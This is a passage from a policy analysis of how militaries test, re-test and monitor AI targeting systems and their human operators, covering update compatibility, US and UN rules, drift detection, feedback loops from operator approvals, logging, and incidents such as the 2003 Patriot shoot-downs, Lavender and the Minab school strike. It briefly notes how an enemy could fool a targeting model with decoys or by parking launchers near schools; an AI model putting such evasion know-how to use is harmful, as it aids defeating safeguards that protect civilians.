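Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse. People who work with an AI learn when to trust it. If a new version makes mistakes in cases the old one handled well, they may keep trusting it in those cases.

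Bansal and colleagues measure the "compatibility" of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. On three real classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing new errors during training, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

In the following invented example, both versions of the recommendation system label the same 1,000 objects. Operators have learned to be suspicious of version 4 in snow.

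| | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in snow | 50 | 10 |
| Errors near farms | 0 | 20 |
| Errors caught in snow | 45 | 9 |
| Errors caught near farms | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong targets approved | 5 | 17 |

Version 5 makes 40 percent fewer errors, but operators approve more than three times as many wrong targets. The compatibility score gives little warning of this, because version 5 gets 930 of the 950 objects that version 4 got right, a score of 98 percent. Testers need to know where the new errors occur as well as how many there are.

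Operators would probably adjust to version 5 if they soon found out what each target had been. After real strikes, they may never find out. A briefing about farm machinery could prevent much of the damage, but when a model is opaque, its developers can warn only about the errors they have discovered.

### What counts as a substantial change

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The difference must be large enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The Department of Defense gives no numerical threshold for such a difference and no example of one.

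Engineers could disagree about whether a retrained network still has the same algorithm. One could argue that it does because its structure has not changed, while another could point out that every one of its 50 million parameters is different. Neither argument helps much in predicting how the weapon will behave, since a small adjustment can greatly affect its behavior in one kind of scene and a large one can have little effect.

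The answer also depends on what the reviewers approved. If they approved a launcher-recognition weapon that its developers retrain every month, the approval may cover all the monthly versions, but if they approved version 4.2, it might not cover version 4.3. The wording is stricter than it looks in one respect, because the comparison is between the modified weapon and the approved one, not last month's version. Twenty small updates could therefore add up to a substantial difference, though someone has to keep making the comparison to detect it.

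None of this applies to the recommendation system. It stays exempt from senior review as long as operators still select each target, no matter how much its developers change it.

The directive's testing rules do apply to it. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not degraded its critical safety features. Any new "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testers to repeat the operational tests on the whole system. For the loitering munition, the states might be searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining could change what the munition identifies as a launcher without changing any of these states, so a tester who looked only for new states might find nothing to test.

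The Department of Defense also requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that make new tests necessary. This calls for a re-test trigger, meaning a defined change after which an earlier assessment no longer counts, but the services must define it themselves. The new tests are meant to confirm that the weapon still avoids unintended engagements and resists outside interference. If operators started approving targets more carelessly after an update, the monitoring might not lead to a new test.

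Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safeguard, but rapid corrections make re-testing harder because each one produces a version that operators have not used.

#### Re-testing and retraining in S. 4682

Senator Kelly's bill is more explicit. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding certain autonomous weapons until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certifies that they have passed tests, "including retesting following any significant software update or change in operational environment". The bill does not define "significant" or specify who decides whether an update qualifies. Because the clause applies to individual updates, not to the total change since certification, a developer might avoid retesting by splitting one large change into several small ones.

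The clause covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision, which leaves out the recommendation system. It also concerns the "secure, safe, and reliable operations" of the weapon, so a munition could pass every new test while its commanders kept planning around the old version's weaknesses.

The bill covers people separately, through a training programme for operators, commanders and supervisors. The programme would include "continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes", without the word "significant" before "changes". Training does not prove that anyone has learned what changed. But the Director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months, with benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". If the Pentagon applied those benchmarks after each update, it would come close to re-testing judgment.

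#### The same adjectives at the UN

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), a draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, uses similar words. It asks states to review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This is a better criterion than a change in "algorithms" because it refers to what the weapon does. However, someone has to measure a modification's impact to know whether it needs a review.

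Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The loitering munition could satisfy this rule and still learn in flight. Its search area, flying time and assigned target type would stay the same, but it could gradually come to classify cement mixers as launchers.

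Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January consultation raised concerns about the word "significantly", and that some called for new training after modifications. The group adopted its final report on September 4, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions that stay within parameters a person has already authorized. That reading seems to allow the munition to keep learning about launchers.

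The overdue revision of the directive could define these terms or make re-testing less demanding. A week after the White House ordered the revision, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concern about any update that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" and asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations. The White House memorandum also gave officials until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and sustaining them in service.

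### Legal reviews of weapons that change

Lawyers may also have to review a weapon again after it changes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, explains that Pentagon policy requires a review of every new or modified weapon.

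The reviewing lawyer asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category, and may also recommend restrictions or training. An update that made operators miss more of the machine's mistakes would rarely change the answers to those three questions, since a weapon can be lawful in general and still lead to careless strikes.

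Under Army rules, the original legal opinion on a fielded weapon becomes invalid if soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. A central office must then write a new opinion. The Lieber Institute article tests this rule with a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. The enemy puts tires on its tanks, friendly sensors stop recognizing the tanks, and engineers respond with a software update. Armies may need such updates within hours.

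It is hard to say whether that update is substantial. The weapon is still meant to destroy tanks, and its effects on them are the same. But if engineers have retrained the model to recognize tanks covered in tires, it may now misidentify a scrap dealer's lorry full of tires as a tank, and nobody will know how often until they test it. The article suggests that the Army define "substantial modification" more strictly, including when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review.

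It also proposes three ways to speed up reviews. Legal advisers in the field could write preliminary opinions. Regional commands could review modifications to a base system that headquarters had already approved. A board at headquarters could set priorities, with software to screen the cases. These proposals would shorten the wait for a lawyer, but a legal adviser in a brigade would still need test results, and might have less access to the engineers who could produce them.

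Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that cutting paperwork cannot solve the problem of re-testing updated systems. Testing a machine-learning system can take longer than developing its next version, and small changes to the training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. If reviewers start only when a system is ready to field, any defect they find may also affect versions that developers have already built on it.

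They propose continuous review, with legal and operational advisers working inside defence companies and giving advice during development, at each company's discretion. Problems would probably be found earlier, and the advisers would understand the system better than someone who receives a file at the end. However, a company could decline advice it disliked, and advisers who had helped shape a design might find it harder to criticize. The military would still have to find out how its operators performed with the finished version.

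### What it costs to test operators again

Testers can calculate how many planted errors they need. Suppose operators caught 90 percent with the old version, and the testers want to notice if the rate has fallen to 80 percent with the new one. They choose 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. They also accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of planted errors for each version is about:

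n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.8, the result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 planted errors for each version. If one case in 20 is planted, operators must review 4,000 cases per version. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 33 operator-hours.

| Fall in the share of errors caught | Share of cases planted | Planted errors | Cases | Operator-hours |
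|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 1 in 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 90% to 80% | 1 in 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 33 |
| 90% to 85% | 1 in 20 | 680 | 13,600 | 113 |
| 90% to 80% | 1 in 2 | 200 | 400 | 3 |

A test in which half the cases are wrong is ten times as quick. It could show that an update has made the errors harder to recognize, but it would be much less likely to show that operators have stopped looking for them, because such frequent errors put operators on their guard.

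Whether 33 hours is too much depends on how often the software changes and how many people share the work. With weekly updates, a single operator would spend most of the working week on tests. In a unit of 20, each operator would spend about 1 hour 40 minutes a week, which is a lot of time but possible. With daily updates, each operator in that unit would spend that long every day, about a fifth of an eight-hour shift.

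If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the test needs 100 operator-hours. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats every planted error as independent. Testers learn less from ten errors shown to one inattentive operator than from ten shown to ten different people. A standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted errors per operator and ρ is the correlation between results from the same operator. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, testers need 380 planted errors instead of 200. Using the same operators for both versions would reduce this increase.

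Testers can also run short of test cases. Planting 200 new errors a week requires 10,400 a year, and the best ones are mistakes the new version makes, so testers can't stockpile them in advance.

It is also hard to choose when to test operators after an update. Testing on the first day measures how they perform before they have learned how the new version behaves, but waiting a month leaves the riskiest weeks untested. If the system is updated weekly, operators are always in their first week with some version, so the first-day result might be the one that matters.

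Testers who compare each version only with the one before can also miss a slow decline. If the share of planted errors that people catch fell from 90 to 88 percent, detecting the change would take about 3,800 planted errors for each version, far more than anyone is likely to use. Five such falls in a row would bring the share down to 80 percent. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed.

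A system that keeps learning may have no fixed version to test. The software could change several times before operators finished 4,000 cases. Testers can save a copy and test that, but the result may not hold for the system after it changes.

### Cheaper checks between full tests

Full tests with operators are slow, so a military would need other methods to decide when to run one, or to limit how much the system can change between tests.

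#### Detecting drift

Drift detection is automatic monitoring for changes in the data that a system receives or produces. Engineers record what was normal when they tested the system, such as the brightness of images, the mix of terrain, and how often the software gave each label. They then compare recent data with that record and investigate if the difference exceeds a limit. The method works with opaque systems because it needs only inputs and outputs.

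One common measure, from credit scoring, is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Engineers sort the data into bands. For each band i, eᵢ is its share in the original data and aᵢ is its share now. For example, 10 percent of the recommendation system's confidence scores might originally have been below 0.7, 30 percent between 0.7 and 0.9, and 60 percent above 0.9. If the shares this week are 20, 40 and 40 percent, the index is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb among lenders, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a major change. These limits can't be used to estimate how many wrong strikes to expect.

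Inputs can change without affecting accuracy, as when a new camera makes every image slightly bluer. Engineers who check 20 unrelated statistics every day, each with a 5 percent chance of triggering wrongly, will also get at least one false alarm on 64 percent of days. People may then start ignoring the alarms, which is the same failure the monitoring was meant to help prevent.

Real problems can also escape notice. One new type of decoy among 10,000 ordinary objects will barely change an average. An opaque model may give the decoy as high a confidence score as a real launcher, so the scores may not reveal the problem either. The meaning of an image can also change. If an army sells old launcher trucks to farmers, a picture that used to show a target may now show a farmer at work.

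The loitering munition has no link that would let engineers monitor its data. It could carry its own drift detector and break off when conditions look unfamiliar, but the detector would need testing too.

#### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

Engineers can keep a set of reference cases, such as 10,000 images with known contents, and run every new version on all of them. This gives them an overall error rate and a list of every case where the answer changed. Cases that went from right to wrong deserve the most attention. In the earlier example, the list would have shown 20 new errors near farms before any operator used version 5.

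The rerun needs no operators, so engineers can repeat it for daily updates. They could, for instance, require a new test with operators if more than 1 percent of the answers go from right to wrong, or if the error rate rises in any one type of terrain. The second condition would have triggered a re-test of version 5. Testers could then base the planted errors on the changed cases, which are the most likely to mislead operators.

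A fixed set of test images becomes outdated as operating conditions change. If a frozen model is used in snow for the first time, rerunning the old images will give the same score as before, because neither the software nor the images have changed. Developers may also adjust their model until it does well on the reference cases without improving it on anything else, so someone outside the development team should hold the images and add new ones. Every unit that learns in operation also needs its own rerun, because 20 munitions that have learned from different flights are 20 different versions of the system.

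The list of changed answers can't show how operators will react. They may check everything more carefully after hearing about a few new errors, or relax because the new version has a better reputation.

#### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also decide beforehand which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does this for AI software through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. The plan has three parts:

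1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need the FDA's approval.

Senior reviewers could treat an autonomous weapon the same way. They might let engineers retrain the loitering munition on new pictures of launchers as long as it made no more errors on the reference cases than before in any type of terrain. A new type of target would need a full review. The directive appears to allow this, since a modified weapon needs a new review only if it falls outside the scope of the previous approval. The reviewers would have to define that scope in terms a tester could check.

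The plan protects only against changes that its limits measure. Version 5 would have met a limit on the total error rate but exceeded a limit on errors in each terrain. An opaque model might also make new errors at dusk, which could go undetected because nobody had thought to measure them separately. For the recommendation system, the plan should also limit how much operators' scores may fall, which requires some of the operator testing that the plan otherwise avoids.

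Medicine is also an easier setting because diseases do not usually change in response to a diagnostic program, while an enemy who learns how a targeting model works will try to defeat it. The changes a military needs most urgently may be the ones its planners could not have listed in advance.

#### Freezing and rolling back

The simplest way to control continual learning is to freeze the model during missions. The munition can still record sensor data, which engineers use afterwards to retrain the model and issue a new version that they can test. This replaces continual learning with periodic updates and ensures that the commander's last briefing describes the software used in the mission.

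However, a frozen munition cannot adapt when the enemy starts covering its tanks in tires. It also sends back no data if it explodes or never returns. If an AI agent keeps a memory of past operations, engineers would have to erase or freeze that memory as well as freezing the parameters.

If a new version turns out to be worse, engineers can go back to the old one, which is called a rollback. They need a complete copy of the old software and its settings. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and some bad strikes may already have happened by then. Engineers can't roll back the software on a munition already in flight if it has no data link.

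The old version may no longer suit the conditions either. Engineers who undo the tire update will get back a model that can't detect the tanks. A rollback is also another version change for operators. Those who spent a month learning to watch for errors near farms must remember to watch for snow again, and recent recruits may never have used the older version.

### When approvals become training data

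Engineers need labelled examples to retrain the recommendation system, and the operators' decisions seem to provide them without extra work. The simplest method is to treat every approved target as a real launcher and every rejected one as a mistake. The system then learns to reproduce the operators' decisions, whether or not they are right.

Suppose the system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. The operators reject 30 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 real launchers. Engineers retrain the model on these decisions, and it learns them perfectly. The table shows what happens if they then run it on the same scenes.

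| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed | 1,000 | 960 |
| Wrong targets proposed | 50 | 20 |
| Targets approved | 960 (96%) | 960 (100%) |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 20 |
| Machine's errors caught | 30 of 50 | 0 of 20 |

Agreement has risen from 96 to 100 percent, but the military strikes the same 960 objects as before, and the operators are no better at spotting mistakes. The machine has stopped proposing the errors they could catch, so only the ones they could not catch remain. It has also stopped proposing the 10 launchers they wrongly rejected, so nobody will review those again.

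Learning from skilled people's corrections is a reasonable way to improve a model. The machine makes fewer wrong proposals, so operators have less to reject. But an official who saw only the agreement rate might conclude that the machine had become almost perfect and no longer needed an operator. The remaining errors are the ones on which the operators' approval provides no evidence.

Careless operators make the loop worse. If they approve all 1,000 proposals, including 50 harmless objects, the engineers label those 50 as launchers and train the model on them. The next version may propose similar objects with higher confidence, and operators who trust high scores will approve them more readily. After a few rounds, a score of 0.97 could partly reflect how often operators approved similar objects in the past.

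Training on operators' rejections can also introduce errors. An operator may reject a correctly identified launcher because it is next to a school. If engineers record the rejection but not the reason, the model may learn that vehicles near schools are not launchers. It would then stop proposing them, and the operator would no longer get to judge whether a strike would be proportionate. An enemy that noticed this could hide its launchers from the software by parking them near schools.

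Opacity makes these effects difficult to find. Engineers can reduce the risk by recording the operator's view of the label separately from the decision to strike, and by using labels from other sources wherever they can. For example, analysts who have not seen the machine's recommendation could identify a random sample of objects, including some that the machine did not propose. Engineers should keep part of that sample out of training and use it to check each new version. If the reference cases were labeled from operators' approvals, the model would appear to improve on a rerun as it learned to copy the operators' mistakes.

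Once an operator approves a planted error, such as a farm truck labeled as a launcher, it looks like any other approved target in the records. Unless testers mark it and engineers remove it before retraining, the next version will learn to classify farm trucks as launchers.

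## Records and investigations from real operations

Records of real operations show what people did when the targets were real, but usually without a reliable answer key.

### What a useful log holds

For each proposal from the imaginary recommendation system, a useful log would hold six kinds of information.

| Entry | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| System version | Separate results before and after an update |
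| Recommendation and confidence | Monitor drift, and estimate the human share of decisions if the log also covers objects the software passed over |
| Information shown to the operator | Work out whether the operator could have spotted a mistake |
| Time spent | Compare it with the time a full check takes |
| Human action, with a reason | Calculate the override rate, and separate doubts about the label from doubts about proportionality |
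| Later finding about the target | Calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ for targets of known identity |

The software can record most of this automatically and prompt the operator for a reason, but someone has to investigate to find out what the target was.

If a system keeps learning, engineers would have to save copies of the model at regular intervals as well as record its version number. Otherwise, they couldn't rerun a suspicious case on the software that produced it.

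The log should also preserve the screen as the operator saw it. When the US Navy investigated the 1988 shoot-down of Iran Air Flight 655, it had tapes from the Aegis system on USS Vincennes. They showed the airliner climbing, while crew members had reported that it was descending. Experts still disagree about whether the crew relied on Aegis too little or too much. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one in which people rejected a correct output. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis gave the airliner the icon of a fighter jet, and blames automation bias. A recording of each crew member's display would at least show what that person saw.

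An article on The Cove proposes that units keep a review record for strikes based on an AI's recommendation. The record would list the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Staff would flag a recommendation if an ally supplied it, if nobody knew where the training data came from, or if developers had recently updated the model. A flagged strike could still go ahead, but the flag would require more documentation and could lead to a review. Reviewers could then look first at strikes made while operators were still getting used to a new version.

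The loitering munition would destroy its log when it attacked. If troops recovered the munitions that found nothing, all the surviving logs would come from missions without an attack. For missions that ended in an attack, investigators would have only what the commander wrote down before launch and whatever they could learn at the site.

### Why error rates from logs are biased

Even a complete log gives a distorted picture of accuracy, because nobody confirms what most rejected targets, and many of those struck, actually were. For example, a rejected truck drives away, and a destroyed one may burn beyond recognition in territory the enemy controls.

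In the earlier example, operators received 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and rejected 30 of the wrong ones and 10 real launchers. Suppose assessors later identify 60 percent of the launchers struck, because exploding rockets are easy to recognize, but only 20 percent of the harmless objects struck.

| | Proposed | Struck | Identified after the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 950 | 940 | 564 |
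| Harmless objects | 50 | 20 | 4 |
| Share that were harmless | 5.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

An official who counted only confirmed cases would put the share of bad strikes at 0.7 percent, about a third of the true figure. The official also couldn't calculate the operators' hit rate, because the 30 errors the operators caught are among the 40 objects they rejected, and nobody identified those objects.

The bias can also make the error rate look too high. Relatives and journalists draw attention to a strike that kills a family, while nobody may confirm that a strike in an empty valley hit a launcher. If assessors identified 80 percent of the harmless objects and 20 percent of the launchers, the same strikes would appear to have an error rate of almost 8 percent. Evaluators can't correct the figure unless they know how likely assessors were to identify each kind of object.

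A better method is to have independent analysts blindly check a random sample of all proposals, including rejected ones, as in the check of training labels. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 wrong proposals, enough for only a rough estimate of the hit rate. Some images would also be too poor for anyone to identify the object.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, one unit destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

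A British board of inquiry reconstructed the Tornado case in findings published in 2004. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated a missile flying straight at them. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for recognizing radar-hunting missiles were also much broader than the Iraqi threat justified.

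The board also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognizing false alarms. Investigators could therefore infer that the crew had little chance to use judgment when firing. The more important choices came earlier, from the people who set the criteria, designed the training and put the battery into action without its communications equipment.

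The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But the records of one event can't show how many other crews would have waited. Testers could find out by putting 30 crews through the same minute in a simulator.

Two shoot-downs also don't show how often the system misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to cause a tragedy eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

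### The 20-second reports from Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, and Abraham reported that the main check was confirming that the target was male.

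The military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to The Cove. It said its systems were meant to help human analysts, not replace them, and that the reported figures were baseless. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target.

The public evidence about review times consists of testimony, because the military has not released its logs. Outsiders can't tell whether a 20-second review was typical, or how much work other analysts had done on a target beforehand. They also can't compare the military's rule about independent verification with what officers did.

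If the officers' account is accurate, what they checked reveals more about their judgment than how long they took. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. A man who shares a militant's name would pass that check however long the officer spent on it.

Abraham also reported that the military had manually checked several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 10 percent of them wrong. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of 37,000 people. Checking a random sample is a good way to avoid the bias in strike records. But outsiders would need to know how the military chose the sample and what it counted as an error before they could rely on the result.

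### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of late November.

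The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing Los Angeles Times reporting, says that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. It adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Repeated reviews add little protection if every reviewer relies on the same outdated entry. In a July letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years.

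#### What role AI played

US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed ways to attack each target. The system's role in Minab is less certain.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
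|---|---|
| US forces used Maven in the campaign | Established: the Pentagon's AI chief described it publicly |
| Maven recommended the school site | People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg, without giving their names |
| Some staff trusted Maven too much | The same kind of source; no published record of how they checked this target |
| Software ordered the strike by itself | No evidence; Bloomberg described a process in which people decided |

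In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who compile target lists, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These early accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. People may have left a school in the database as a military site, and staff may then have trusted Maven's output, which repeated the mistake. Albergotti also argues that software comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the change at the site.

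Reports differ on whether anyone received a warning. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. But Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. Sources told CNN that the commanders did this for "expediency".

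Someone who assumes that the data are current when no warning appears is relying too much on the software. Dismissing a warning is a different mistake, and may reflect too little reliance on the software. Different people could have made these two mistakes in Minab. Investigators could tell them apart with a log of each warning, who saw it and who dismissed it.

It is also unclear how long anyone spent on the school. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long people spent on each target, because analysts had prepared many of the targets in advance and many people worked at once. Public reports also don't establish whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

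The military's routine assessments after a strike were poorly suited to answer these questions. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages within a week, including a check of whether the missiles had hit the intended target. The Minab strike could pass that check even though the target was a school. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April.

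#### The September hearing

On September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

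One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes are inevitable. That is plausible at the pace of the Iran campaign, but Feldstein gave no review times. The hearing included neither testimony from the people who approved the target nor logs of what they saw, so it left unclear how they exercised judgment in Minab.

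### A repository for incidents and near misses

Investigations usually follow disasters, so they miss the occasions when an operator stopped a bad strike. Senator Kelly's bill, S. 4682, would create a central repository that covers both. The text published by the U.S. Senate would require reports of:

- malfunctions that affect the use of force;
- unintended or anomalous behaviour by a weapon;
- cases in which an autonomous weapon or AI system selected or engaged a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it;
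- failures of interaction between people and machines that affect control;
- other safety-related events chosen by the Secretary of Defense.

Reports of targets that were wrongly selected but never struck would be the most useful for measuring judgment. Suppose the recommendation system labels a school bus as a rocket launcher and the operator rejects the target. An ordinary log would show only a rejection. If someone confirmed that it was a bus, the report would show that the operator caught an error, and testers could insert the same error into a simulator.

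Taken literally, the rule might cover every wrong proposal. At 60 proposals an hour and an error rate of 5 percent, an operator who noticed every mistake would have to file three reports an hour. Software could create a short report whenever an operator gave "wrong label" as the reason for a rejection, and analysts could then investigate a sample.

It is less clear whether Minab would belong in the repository. If Maven recommended the school, it selected a target contrary to the commanders' intent, assuming they meant to hit a military site. If people chose the target and Maven only helped plan the attack, the incident might not qualify. If the rule covered every wrong target in an operation using AI, people could file a report without first settling the software's role.

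The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill also included a repository. Kelly's bill would go further by creating an office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm. These investigations could supply some of the findings about struck targets that logs lack. According to Crootof, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for such work after 2022 but later eliminated their positions. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without checks after operations, militaries can't tell whether their AI tools make things better or worse.

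### Blame, secrecy and under-reporting

Operators may hide mistakes that could end their careers. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to model its repository on aviation safety reporting, as far as practicable. In the best-known American system, which began in 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

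The bill doesn't guarantee similar protection. It would let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal, but it doesn't clearly protect an operator who admits to approving a target without looking. It would also put the repository under the Secretary of Defense, who runs the department that could punish that operator.

The case for immunity is strong when an operator reports an honest mistake that harmed nobody. Such mistakes are also the easiest to hide. Ramos took responsibility at once after the 2009 friendly-fire incident in Afghanistan, but that incident wounded two Rangers and would have been hard to conceal. A blanket amnesty would be wrong, because it could protect people who commit war crimes.

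Crootof argues that militaries need more accountability for accidents, including compensation for victims, so that they have a reason to learn. This can coexist with confidential reporting, since a government can compensate a victim's family without punishing the operator who explained what went wrong.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing reports than to collecting them. An enemy who read that the software often mistook a certain farm machine for a launcher would know how to build a decoy. Kelly's bill would therefore apply the usual classification rules and give Congress classified briefings at least twice a year. Outsiders would learn little, and they already struggle to find out which strikes involved AI. According to Airwars, the US did not publicly link particular strikes to machine learning until February 2024. The Pentagon could still publish totals, such as the number of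 reports and the share it had investigated.

Secrecy within a military is harder to justify. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about Minab, while commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. The two Patriot shoot-downs were ten days apart, so a warning about misclassified aircraft may have to reach other units within days. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to share appropriate findings internally, but it sets no deadline.

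Operators would under-report errors even if they trusted the system, because they can't report the ones they don't notice. Suppose two units each receive 20 wrong proposals. The careful unit catches 16 and reports 12, while the careless one catches 4 and reports 3. An official who counted reports might conclude that the careless unit had the safer system. For the same reason, more reports after an update could mean that the software got worse or that operators became more alert.

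Auditors can estimate how many wrong proposals go unreported by comparing reports with a random sample of logged proposals. If the sample contains ten wrong proposals and the unit reported three of them, it probably reports about 30 percent, though ten cases are too few for a precise figure. Auditors should also record whether the operators approved or rejected the other seven, because operators who approved a wrong proposal missed the error, but those who rejected one may have only failed to report it.

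## Setting a pass mark and combining the measures

Suppose the operators of the recommendation system catch 80 percent of planted errors, forecast its mistakes fairly well, and make better decisions with it than it would make alone. Their commander still has to decide whether they may use it tonight. More testing could make these measurements more precise, but any way of choosing a pass mark involves a judgment about values.

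### Four ways to choose

Officials could require operators using the system to do at least as well as trained people working without it. Testers would need to allow a margin, because no test can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Suppose people working without the system approve wrong targets 3 percent of the time, and officials will tolerate any rate below 4 percent with it. If testers accept a 5 percent chance of passing operators whose true rate is 4 percent, and want an 80 percent chance of passing those whose true rate is 3 percent, they need about 3,600 decisions from each group.

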